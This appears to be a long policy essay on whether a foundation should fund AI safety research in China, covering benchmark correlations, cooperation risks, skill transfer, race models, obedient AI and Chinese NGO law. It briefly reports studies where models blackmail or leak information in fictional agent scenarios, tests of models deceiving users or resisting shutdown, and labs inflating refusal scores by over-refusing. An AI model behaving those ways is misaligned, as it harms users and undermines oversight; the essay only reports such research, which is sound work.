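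However, these correlations compare finished models, and a funder wants to know how a particular research project will affect capabilities. The high correlation for TruthfulQA doesn't prove that studying truthfulness makes models more capable. Nor does the negative correlation for jailbreaks prove that better defences have no capability externality, since a company may be able to sell a well-defended model to banks that would refuse a less secure one.

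A more direct test would be to apply the new method to a copy of a model and compare the copy with the original on both safety and capability. Ren and colleagues mention this practice but observe that researchers tend to abandon such norms when a test becomes popular. A foundation could make the comparison a condition of funding. This would reveal the direct externality, but not the commercial one.

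### Newer tests

The models in that study are now old, but later work has largely confirmed the problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 56 tests on 53 models and analysed the 48 that gave usable results. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour all correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capability tests were negative. The results were similar for models from before and after October 2024.

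Desai and colleagues' finding on bias goes further than that of Ren and colleagues, who in 2024 judged most bias tests to be fairly independent of capability. Desai and colleagues looked closely at one widely used score, based on questions such as whether John or Maria is strong when the passage says only that both go to the gym. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may one that reasons poorly, and the score was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests.

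The exceptions were tests of refusal, which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and tests of over-refusal, which measure whether it also refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. A laboratory could therefore improve its refusal score by making its model refuse more requests of all kinds, which would not make the model more capable and might not make it much safer.

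Safety tests that do not track capability still measure different qualities. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the 2024 data and found that many of these tests had very low correlations with one another, apart from three that all measured resistance to jailbreaks. Research that helps models resist jailbreaks may therefore not reduce flattery.

Results for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf as well as answering questions, are more encouraging for keeping the two kinds of research apart. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents tend to choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its standing in a popular ranking of general quality. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the knowledge of about twenty models with their behaviour. More knowledgeable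 models completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). With 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, and the uncertainty was large enough that either figure could be close to the truth.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge differed in safety from one developer to another. If that difference comes from how developers train their models, they can make a model safer without first making it more capable, and some safety research can do little for capabilities. But researchers have to choose their safety tests carefully. In one of the four agent tests that Wang and colleagues examined, a model labels records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored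 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Even a safety method that doesn't advance capabilities as a side effect can be risky to develop with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks. Cooperation may advance the world's most capable AI systems, whoever owns them. It may help the rival catch up or get ahead. It may expose sensitive information unrelated to AI, such as the weak points of a power grid. And it may give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

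The first two are easy to confuse. If Chinese and American researchers jointly discovered a better way to train models and published it, everyone would advance, and the American lead might stay the same. If Americans taught Chinese researchers a technique that American companies already used, the gap would narrow, but the world's best models would be no better. A funder worried about dangerous AI in general should care more about the joint discovery, while one worried about China should care more about the shared technique.

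Bucknall and colleagues then judged how much of each risk four areas of work would pose. They relied on expert judgement and examples rather than measurements, and did not consider how useful each area would be.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
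| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

**Verification** means checking whether a claim about an AI system is true. A developer might say that it trained a model on particular data, or used no more than a certain amount of computing power, and an inspector would confirm or refute this. The inspector need not discover anything new about the model, so the work does little to help anyone improve one. The two sides can also agree beforehand what the inspector may see. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution.

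Verification still carries some risk. The designers of a device that measures how a chip is used may need to know a lot about the chip, and an inspector in a data centre may notice how the guards and locks work. A government that helped write the checking software could leave itself a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in public and paying people who find flaws in it.

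**Protocols** are written procedures that set out, for example, what a company should do when a model passes a danger threshold, or which accidents it should report and to whom. They do best in the table because they mostly record what both sides already know. Participants can leave out anything secret, and nobody needs access to anyone else's models. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

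**Infrastructure** includes shared software and computers for safety research. Software for running safety tests, such as Britain's published Inspect, usually reveals little that would help build more capable models. A shared cluster of chips is riskier because the same chips can train a more capable model, though sharing them would make it easier for each side to notice what the other was running.

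**Evaluations** are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A test for a dangerous ability can, in at least three ways, teach people how to produce that ability, even though the test itself does not change the model.

An evaluator testing whether a model could break into a company's network may wrongly conclude that it can't if the model fails a single, poorly designed test. Careful evaluators therefore try different instructions, give the model better tools and let it make many attempts, to find the most it can do. This process, called elicitation, also produces a recipe for getting better attacks out of the model, which a colleague in a military laboratory could use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Evaluators find the phrase useful, and some developers now put it directly into the instructions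 for their reasoning models.

A good test of a dangerous capability also helps people who want to build it. Someone developing an AI to attack networks has to know whether each version is better than the last, and can use the test to find out. The test questions may also reveal dangerous knowledge. To ask whether a model can help with the hardest step in making a biological weapon, the evaluator must know which step is hardest, and the question may reveal it to others.

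This applies to some evaluations more than others. A test for flattery or false statements reveals no weapons secrets, and research on how to make tests reliable can use harmless examples. A foundation could fund tests of a model's tendencies, such as whether it tries to avoid supervision, and leave tests of weapons knowledge to governments. Bucknall and colleagues say their ratings are no reason to avoid evaluations altogether.

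The four risks would be somewhat different for a foreign foundation, because the framework concerns cooperation in which both sides contribute knowledge. Researchers in Beijing who worked on Chinese models with foreign money would learn few of the foundation's secrets. But the foundation would see little of what they did with an elicitation method after reporting it, and the laboratory would be the first to use it.

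The safer areas in the table are also less suited to diverting capabilities researchers. Work on protocols, the safest area, needs lawyers, standards specialists and a few engineers to advise them, so it could not keep twenty people who train large models busy for three years. Verification could employ more engineers, but mostly specialists in cryptography and chips. A foundation that wants to fill capabilities researchers' time therefore has reason to fund evaluations and infrastructure, where the risks are greater.

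### Topics that both countries raise

A low-risk topic is of little use if only one side cares about it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents by governments, companies and others. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

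Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap on two risks, unreliable AI systems and users' lack of information about the systems they deal with. They also found strong overlap on using AI to improve safety, for instance by finding flaws in software, and on bringing companies, academics and officials together. The overlap was moderate on many of the subjects a safety foundation might fund, including robustness, interpretability, dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and watermarks that identify AI-generated content. Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap.

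Rival states can easily agree on reliability, partly because it is good for business. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines it as the ability to perform as required without failure, which also describes a good product. A grant to make Chinese AI agents more reliable would probably also advance capabilities substantially, since unreliability is one reason companies don't give agents more work. Shared interest in a topic therefore doesn't show that it is safe to fund, and may sometimes suggest that it isn't.

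The moderate topics often mean different things in the two countries. Documents from both mention the danger of AI helping people make chemical weapons. But a Chinese AI safety test classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, whereas American documents discussed how much a model would help someone who could already search the internet. Researchers on a joint project would have to agree on which of these problems they were studying before designing an experiment.

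A few topics do well on both counts. Watermarking falls under verification, and both countries want it. Both also worry about thieves copying the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could agree on security standards without revealing their own defences. As a precedent from nuclear safety, in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without giving away anything about the weapon.

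Siddiqui and colleagues recommend discussing different topics in different forums. Governments would discuss national-security tests and how to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would cover reliability, robustness and deliberate attempts to break models, but only as commercial product safety issues. Scientists in unofficial dialogues could discuss how to use AI for safety research.

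The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and the American side relies heavily on an executive order by President Biden that the government has since withdrawn, so the overlap may be smaller now, at least in official language. A shared phrase in two policy documents is also a weak basis for a research programme, so a foundation would do better to use the list to choose subjects to ask Chinese researchers about.

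### The same training for both kinds of work

Choosing topics carefully does less to keep safety skills separate from capabilities skills. Someone who tests large models for deception learns to run them efficiently, retrain them, and work out why they behave strangely. Capabilities teams need the same skills, and engineers keep them after the grant ends, even though the foundation can keep sensitive results out of publications.

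In the history of RLHF, people carried knowledge between safety and capabilities research. Some of Christiano's team went on to put the method into OpenAI's products. His manager when he began, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models. According to the commenter who disputed Christiano's estimates, Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. If so, having staff who had used the method let a laboratory adopt it quickly, which most companies could not do from the published papers alone.

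Christiano thinks the better argument that he and his colleagues did harm is that researchers who cared about safety helped train early language models. He thinks this may have mattered more than RLHF, the method they invented.

Microsoft's computer science laboratory in Beijing is a similar example. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as a leading Chinese AI company. They say that foreign ventures like this laboratory gave China's technology industry a significant boost. A foreign-funded safety institute in Beijing could also train the founders of future AI companies, even if, unlike Microsoft's laboratory, it was meant to limit Chinese capabilities.

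These are famous people, and their careers don't show how often ordinary safety researchers move to capabilities work. A foundation that awarded grants by lottery to measure relabelling could also measure how often this happens. It would have to ask both funded and unfunded applicants what work they did, since a job title such as "research engineer" covers both safety and capabilities work.

A simple calculation shows what matters. Let *h*₀ be the share of grantees who would have ended up in capabilities work without the grant, *h*₁ the share who end up there after it, and *g* the amount by which the training makes them more productive in that work. Ignoring replacement, the grant reduces capabilities work in the long run only if

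- *h*₁ × (1 + *g*) < *h*₀

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundation trains 50 students, of whom 20 would have gone into capabilities work without the grant and 15 do with it. If the training makes those 15 people 20 percent more productive, they do as much capabilities work as 18 untrained people, so the grant has reduced the total. If it makes them 50 percent more productive, they do the work of 22.5, and the grant has helped the companies. The total is unchanged if training raises their productivity by one third.

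This calculation counts only the effect on capabilities work. The other 35 students may do excellent safety research, and even those who join companies may bring useful habits. An engineer who has spent three years studying deception might notice it in a new model when nobody else does. A foundation interested in additionality can accept some people moving into capabilities work, but if the aim is diversion, such moves can undo the whole programme after the grants have ended.

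### Skills by research area

How large *g* is likely to be depends on the subject. The differences below are matters of judgement, since nobody has measured them.

Research on new training methods transfers almost completely to capabilities work. Developing the next version of RLHF would require the same code, large computers and feel for why training goes wrong as other work on training, so someone who did this for three years would hardly have left capabilities research.

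Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are the next hardest to separate from capabilities research, because they depend on elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. Evaluators also learn what rival models can and cannot do, which developers would want to know. Evaluations of flattery or deception overlap less with capabilities research, but they still teach people to work with large models.

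Interpretability is harder to classify. RAND notes that interpretability results have occasionally led to more efficient designs, but many interpretability projects use small models and have little to do with running a large training job. Someone coming from such a project might need months to become useful to a capabilities team.

Verification research builds few skills that help with training models. A specialist who designs a device to record a chip's activity doesn't learn to build a better chatbot by doing so. But skill in designing such devices could be useful to Chinese chipmakers, and Chinese AI laboratories lack advanced chips. A funding government might consider helping the chipmakers worse than helping the laboratories with their models. Cryptographic verification methods that work on any chip avoid most of this problem.

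The skills used in watermarking, incident reporting and writing protocols probably transfer least to capabilities research. Someone who spends three years defining what counts as an AI accident will learn little about training models. Proving mathematically that a system meets its specification is also fairly far removed from ordinary capabilities work, partly because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, existing methods cannot yet handle language models.

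It is hard to make good use of capable engineers in safety research without also helping capabilities work. Researchers who move far from their old subject tend to do worse work, so an engineer from a training team would probably do her best safety research on training methods or evaluations. Her results in those areas are the most likely to help her old laboratory, and the work would keep her skills fresh if she returns. If she moved to incident reporting instead, her results would be harmless and her old skills would fade, but the foundation would be paying an engineer's salary for work that a good lawyer might do better.

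## Would a safer rival be less dangerous?

A foundation that chooses topics well might fund safety research in Beijing that does almost nothing for capabilities. If the research succeeds, Chinese AI systems will fail less often. That should make everyone safer, unless Chinese developers respond by building faster or trusting AI with more, or American developers speed up to keep ahead. Taking more risk because something has become safer is called risk compensation. RAND compares it to driving faster because the car has seatbelts and good brakes.

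### Accidents that cross borders

The case for helping a rival is that its accidents can hurt other countries. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, imagine an AI adviser that misreads intelligence reports, concludes that an attack is imminent and recommends striking first. If the Chinese military used that adviser, Americans would be among the people who would benefit most from fixing it.

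Sheehan calls his version of this argument "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. He doubts that the two governments could now agree on binding rules and treats any such agreement as a bonus. Meanwhile, they could tell each other about new threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities, either in their official dialogue or, for less sensitive matters, in unofficial (Track II) talks. He expects both countries to benefit, since Chinese researchers have been very inventive with little computing power and may make the next breakthrough in testing.

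His example of a technique worth giving even to adversaries is one that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and funders could look for research with a similar balance. But he would not loosen chip controls in exchange for more safety work from China, because he thinks a country that does such work as a concession will do it half-heartedly. Similarly, a laboratory that studies safety only because a foreigner pays for it may do the minimum and stop when the grant ends.

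### Locks on nuclear weapons

The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, a nuclear lock whose basic design the United States shared with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Nobody can launch or detonate a weapon fitted with the lock without a secret code, which the operator receives only in a crisis. The lock reduces the danger that an officer will start a nuclear war without permission. President Eisenhower had secretly authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that a subordinate might do something foolish.

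Explaining the early locks gave away no weapons secrets, and Bucknall and colleagues add that both countries could see they would benefit from fewer accidents. A lock also doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

The United States later decided not to share the technology with Pakistan. According to RAND, American officials feared that firmer control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness, raising the total risk. RAND also says that a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered sharing with both Pakistan and China, even though circumstances tended to favour it.

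So the same lock can reduce risk in one country and increase it in another. It helps most where the weapons would be ready for use anyway. If a country keeps its weapons in storage because it fears an accident, it may take them out once they have locks.

AI in China probably includes both situations. Dozens of companies compete to release the best model, and few seem to be waiting for better safety research, so improving their safety methods should mostly reduce risk. Armed forces have been more cautious. Stafford and colleagues note that the major powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. More reliable AI could weaken that caution while the systems are still far from safe.

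### How much faster is too much?

A very simple formula shows what risk compensation can do:

- risk = speed ÷ safety knowledge

Speed here means how quickly developers build and use more powerful AI. If speed and safety knowledge both start at 1 and safety knowledge rises by 25 percent, risk falls by 20 percent, to 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. If developers then go 25 percent faster, risk returns to its original level. If they go 40 percent faster, risk is 12 percent above that level.

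Sheehan's technique does well by this measure. If "25 percent safer" means 25 percent more safety knowledge, and the 2 percent gain in capability adds 2 percent to speed, risk falls by about 18 percent. Developers would have to speed up by a further 23 percent to cancel the benefit.

A smaller speedup is enough to cancel the benefit when only one country learns the technique. Suppose China and the United States each start with a risk of 1, for a total of 2. The technique reduces China's risk to 0.8 and the total to 1.8. If both countries then go just over 11 percent faster, the total is 2 again. The United States could also cancel the benefit alone by going 20 percent faster, perhaps because it feared that a safer China would overtake it. This is a good reason for a foundation to publish the research it funds, so that both countries can use it.

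The formula leaves out who wins the race and what the winner does with powerful AI. It also cannot predict how much faster anyone will go. Economists and political scientists study that using models in which each competitor chooses how much risk to take.

### Why racers skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the classic model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

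A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If there are *n* teams and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, itself included, each will choose

- *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1

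For two bitter rivals, with *e* and *μ* both equal to 1, *s* is 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the two rivals are half as hostile, they take every precaution and there is no disaster. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging teams.

Their model has no separate variable for safety knowledge, but one is easy to add, and the result then depends on what the knowledge does. Research might reduce the speed a team loses for the same protection by 20 percent. The two bitter rivals then take more precautions, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. Or research might make skipping precautions 20 percent less dangerous. The rivals then skip more of them, *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent. Further progress of this kind keeps raising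 the risk until the rivals take no precautions at all, when it reaches 67 percent. Progress beyond that point lowers the risk, but it returns to 50 percent only when skipping precautions is half as dangerous as it was at the start.

A quick, reliable test for deception, for example, makes precautions easier to take, because it takes a developer an afternoon instead of a month. A system that limits the damage when a model misbehaves makes it less dangerous to skip such tests. Most safety methods probably do some of both, but a foundation worried about risk compensation would have reason to prefer the test.

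### When better safety raises the risk

Stafford and colleagues study the problem directly, with states instead of teams. Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and has some chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, at a higher risk of disaster. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can use it safely. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by *e*, which again measures enmity but is always less than 1.

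Safety research can make the most powerful version of an AI system less dangerous, which makes a disaster less likely if states behave as before. But a state that was waiting, or using the weaker version, may now decide that the powerful one is safe enough to use, and its rival may feel pressure to use it too.

The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster when one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. The settings come from Stafford and colleagues' charts, as does the assumption that the states behave as safely as their interests allow.

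| Danger each time a state uses its most powerful version | Chance of disaster, moderate enmity (*e* = 0.3) | Chance of disaster, high enmity (*e* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

Moderately hostile states do not use the most powerful version when its danger is 22 percent. At 18 percent they use it only if the weaker state has caught up, and at 16 percent they always use it. Safety research that reduces the danger from 22 to 16 percent therefore makes a disaster about four times as likely, because the states start using that version. Even if research reduces the danger to 6 percent, a disaster is still more likely than it was at 22 percent.

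Very hostile states use the most powerful version however safe it is, so every safety improvement reduces the risk. Safety research is therefore least likely to backfire between states that are already reckless. But more hostility never reduces the risk in this model and often increases it.

Better safety knowledge raises risk when fear of a disaster was holding the competitors back and the improvement is large enough to end their restraint but too small to make the technology safe. Stafford and colleagues prove that this can happen between evenly matched states if the weaker version of the technology works moderately well and is fairly safe, since otherwise the states would have less reason to settle for it.

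They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making the weaker version safer so that states choose it. Waiting would be hard for a foundation that pays researchers in the rival country, because those researchers would know the results before the foundation did. The second suggestion is easier to follow. A foundation could, for example, fund safeguards for AI that advises a human commander but not for fully autonomous weapons.

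### Newer models and an experiment

Two recent economic models support the distinction between making caution easier and making recklessness less dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology that could destroy them both, where a firm that stops cannot start again. If the danger is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever the other does. Each would rather stop when the danger is high, provided the other stops too. Research that made every stage of development less dangerous could therefore lead the firms to continue for longer.

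*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume development while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The technology poses no danger as long as it stays within what people know how to make safe. Faster safety progress makes it easier for firms to hold back, because they lose less by waiting for safety to catch up. But if research only makes it less dangerous to go beyond the safe limit, racing becomes more attractive.

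The faster safety research advances, the smaller the risk needed to make holding back worthwhile for the two firms together. In a simple case, profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race, and the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far beyond the limit they go. If safety knowledge advances half as fast as the firms could, staying within the limit lowers profit growth by 5 percentage points a year, so the firms are jointly better off doing so only if racing carries a yearly risk of at least 5 percent. If safety knowledge advances 80 percent as fast, a risk of 2 percent is enough. The firms may still race, since each must trust the other to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

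Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares safety research with slowing down. In his scenario, three laboratories give 5 percent of their computing power to safety and race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three raise the safety share to 25 percent, the chance falls to about 54 percent. A common limit on capabilities research stretches the period to 69 months and reduces the chance to about 4 percent. These figures are not forecasts. In this scenario, safety research makes even a race less dangerous, but a common limit reduces the danger much more.

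Slowing only China would not bring the full advantage of a shared slowdown. In Gan's analysis, when one laboratory holds back alone, the others slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), about 340 people played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also earned more. Unsafe moves raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

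Players whose maximum risk of a setback was 60 percent did not make more unsafe moves than those whose maximum was 90 percent. This counts against strong risk compensation, at least in that range. The other player mattered more. People were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. But a setback in the game harmed only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides. Heads of government also may not behave like volunteers in a game.

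### Knowing what the other side is doing

Sheehan expects talks to reduce risk in another way, because leaders who know nothing about the other country's precautions will assume it has none and feel pressure to drop their own. The experiment gives this some support, since players were more likely to switch to safe moves when their opponent had just played safe.

Armstrong and colleagues, however, find that information can make a race more dangerous. In their model, two bitter rivals have a 50 percent chance of disaster when neither knows its own skill or the other's, and a 67 percent chance when they fully know each other's skill. The leading side has a strong reason to drop precautions when it sees its rival close behind.

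The two views are compatible, because Sheehan wants the countries to learn about each other's safety practices, while in the model the harm comes from learning about capabilities. In practice, the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate. A Chinese scientist who explains how her laboratory tests a new model for dangerous abilities also reveals something about what the model can do. A foundation that funded visits between laboratories might therefore prefer that scientists discuss testing methods rather than their latest results.

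How quickly each side learns that the other has stopped also matters. In *Racing to Ruin*, if each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, both stop before the danger passes a certain point. If they find out very slowly, they may never stop. Scientists who meet once a year could hardly provide this information quickly enough, but they could help design monitoring to provide it.

### Who wins, and what they do

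A programme that reduces accidents can still leave Americans worse off if it helps China win. In the models, enmity measures how bad a rival's win would be. An invented example shows by calculation how much the decision to share a safety method can depend on enmity. The United States is in the lead and is deciding whether to share the method.

| | Disaster | China wins | United States wins |
|---|---|---|---|
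| Without sharing | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| With sharing | 16% | 30% | 54% |

Sharing reduces the chance of disaster by 4 percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese victory by 10. For the United States, sharing is worthwhile only if it considers a Chinese victory less than 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Someone who fears human extinction will put the figure far below 40 percent and share. Someone who expects the worst disaster to be a serious industrial accident may well refuse. People who agree about how well the method works may therefore still disagree about helping China with safety, because they differ in what they most fear.

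Keeping China behind can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when enmity is high and the weaker state's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning, that state will gamble on methods it does not yet understand. If it catches up, it can achieve the same thing more safely. China may be such a state, because its models are several months behind but it has many good engineers. But when enmity is only moderate, or the weaker state has little chance of winning, the race becomes more dangerous as that state catches up.

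These calculations also leave out much of the harm governments do on purpose. A government could use well-tested AI for cyberattacks, surveillance or war. RAND warns that militaries are more likely to use trustworthy, controllable AI, which could make China a more formidable competitor. China could also deploy slightly safer but still unreliable systems where they might start a crisis.

### Obedient machines

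Some people object that much of what researchers call safety is really obedience. A method that makes AI do what its developer intends will also make it do what the Chinese government intends. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can train a model to respect freedom and equality or, as RAND points out, to follow Communist Party ideology. The joint laboratory Goldstein and Salib propose would use this flexibility to fit the American and Chinese versions of its AI to each country's political values.

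An AI system's obedience matters because governments have always needed people to carry out their orders. Police officers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and censors may let banned material through. An AI system that never refused would remove this check, and better safety research would mean a government could rely on such a system more.

The nuclear locks raised a similar problem, because they strengthened a government's control over its own weapons and the United States gave the design to a government it deeply distrusted. A bomb that only the Kremlin could fire was still safer for Americans than one a rebellious officer could also fire. Similarly, a very powerful AI that nobody controlled would not help Chinese dissidents, and it could harm people everywhere.

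Refusing to help may also achieve little. RAND acknowledges that China's researchers would probably discover most of the same methods eventually, although it thinks a delay of even a few months could matter if AI were advancing quickly. The Chinese government also has its own reasons to want obedient AI and does not need a foreign charity to fund the research.

This reply is convincing for future systems that might escape human control altogether, but weaker for the systems that police forces use today. Nobody expects a surveillance camera to escape human control, and making one more reliable mainly helps the people who operate it. A foundation could avoid some of the problem by funding tests of whether a model deceives its users or resists being shut down, rather than methods for training models to follow orders. But developers use test results to improve their models, so even these grants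 would make the government's models somewhat more obedient.

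## Would the host government allow it?

The Chinese government can stop a foundation's payments even if the foundation decides that a safer China is worth paying for. A host government can consent to a foreign programme, tolerate it or prohibit it. Its attitude affects both whether the programme exists and who takes part.

Consent means the government has formally agreed, as Russia did when it helped found the Moscow centre. Scientists can then take the money without fear, and their institutes can plan around it. In return the government gets a say in the work, usually including a veto, so the programme can do only what the government allows.

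Under toleration, officials know about the money and neither approve it nor stop it. The programme has more freedom to choose its aims, but it has to stay small and inconspicuous, and it can end at any time. If there is a one in five chance each year that officials end the programme, a three-year grant has about an even chance of running its full term (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A professor can accept those odds because she keeps her post if the money stops. An engineer who resigned from DeepSeek to take the grant may not get his job back and may have attracted police attention. Toleration therefore tends to deter the people whose departure would reduce capabilities work.

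If the host government prohibited this funding, the only scientists left to fund would be those who emigrate or are willing to break the law. A foundation that sent money despite the ban would endanger its grantees.

### How Russia changed its mind

Russia went from consent to prohibition in about twenty years, and even at the start its consent was incomplete. The government signed the agreement to create the Moscow centre in 1992, but parliament never ratified it, and the centre operated under a provisional protocol.

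The Russian government only tolerated private donors. In January 1995 a Moscow newspaper published a report in which the security service accused American foundations and universities, including Soros's foundation, of gathering intelligence under cover of research. Scientists defended the foundation at parliamentary hearings, and the grants continued because the government had no money to replace them. Critics also complained that foreign donors encouraged scientists to leave Russia, and Ganguli's later results gave that complaint some support.

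Oil prices rose steeply after 1999, so the state could again pay its own scientists. Relations with the West also deteriorated, especially after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. In August 2010 President Medvedev ordered Russia to withdraw from the centre, which officials said had achieved its purpose. The withdrawal took effect in 2015, and the centre moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

In the same year a new law allowed prosecutors to declare a foreign organisation "undesirable", which makes it an offence for Russians to take part in its work. Soros's Open Society Foundations went on the list that November. The government also labelled the Dynasty Foundation a "foreign agent". Dynasty supported Russian science with money that Dmitry Zimin, a Russian telephone entrepreneur, kept abroad. He closed the foundation within months. In 2021 prosecutors added Bard College to the list of undesirable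 organisations. The American college had run a joint programme with St Petersburg State University for more than twenty years.

China today is much more like the Russia of 2010 than the Russia of 1992. But it has far more international science to lose than Russia did, which gives it a reason to be selective about what it forbids.

### Chinese rules on foreign money

In mainland China, the main obstacle for a foreign charity is a law on overseas non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that took effect in January 2017. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, drafted and administers it. The law's English text, published as Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法* (2018), covers foundations, think tanks and other non-profits from outside the mainland. They may work in science, among other fields, but they may not carry out or finance any activity on the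 mainland unless they have registered an office or filed papers for a temporary activity.

To register an office in China, a foundation must have operated abroad for more than two years and must find an officially listed Chinese organisation willing to supervise it. Every year it must submit a plan and an audited report on the previous year. The police can question its staff, enter its premises and copy its papers. Sidel (2021), in *Securitizing Overseas Nonprofit Work in China*, counted 591 registered offices after nearly five years under these rules, about half of them belonging to business and trade associations.

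Temporary activities are easier to arrange, and Sidel counted 3,755 filings for them. The foundation needs a Chinese partner, which must file papers at least fifteen days before the work begins, stating its purpose, place, duration, cost and source of funding. An activity can last at most a year before the partner has to file again, so the three-year grant to twenty researchers in Beijing would need three filings, and officials could object to any of them.

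The money has to pass through the bank account of the registered office or the Chinese partner, so a foundation without an office couldn't pay scientists directly, as the Moscow centre did, or send thousands of them $500 each, as Soros did. In serious cases the police can detain a Chinese citizen for up to ten days for knowingly taking money from an unregistered foreign group. The group is barred from China for five years.

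The list of possible partners matters most for anyone who wants to reduce capabilities work. It includes government bodies, public institutions and registered social organisations, but no companies. The law also forbids foreign NGOs to finance profit-making activities. A foundation might be able to fund a Tsinghua professor or a state-backed laboratory, but it would have great difficulty paying ByteDance or DeepSeek to move their engineers to safety research. It could instead ask the engineers to resign and join a university project, which would be legal but much more conspicuous. Officials could then invoke another article, which bars foreign NGOs from harming China's "national and social interests", and could do so easily if the programme openly aimed to slow Chinese AI.

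The law makes an exception for universities and scientific institutes. A British university, for example, can cooperate with a Chinese one under separate education rules. When the law was new, Hogan Lovells' *Chinese new law on foreign NGOs* advised that such institutions did not need to register or file. A foundation could try to use this exception by giving its money to the British university.

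Sidel thinks the exception had shrunk to almost nothing by 2021. He describes Chinese universities where even a small project with a foreign non-profit needed approval from several levels of the Communist Party and academic leadership, then from the university's own security staff, and then from police and education officials outside the university. He thinks this had ended most such collaborations, apart from some non-sensitive research.

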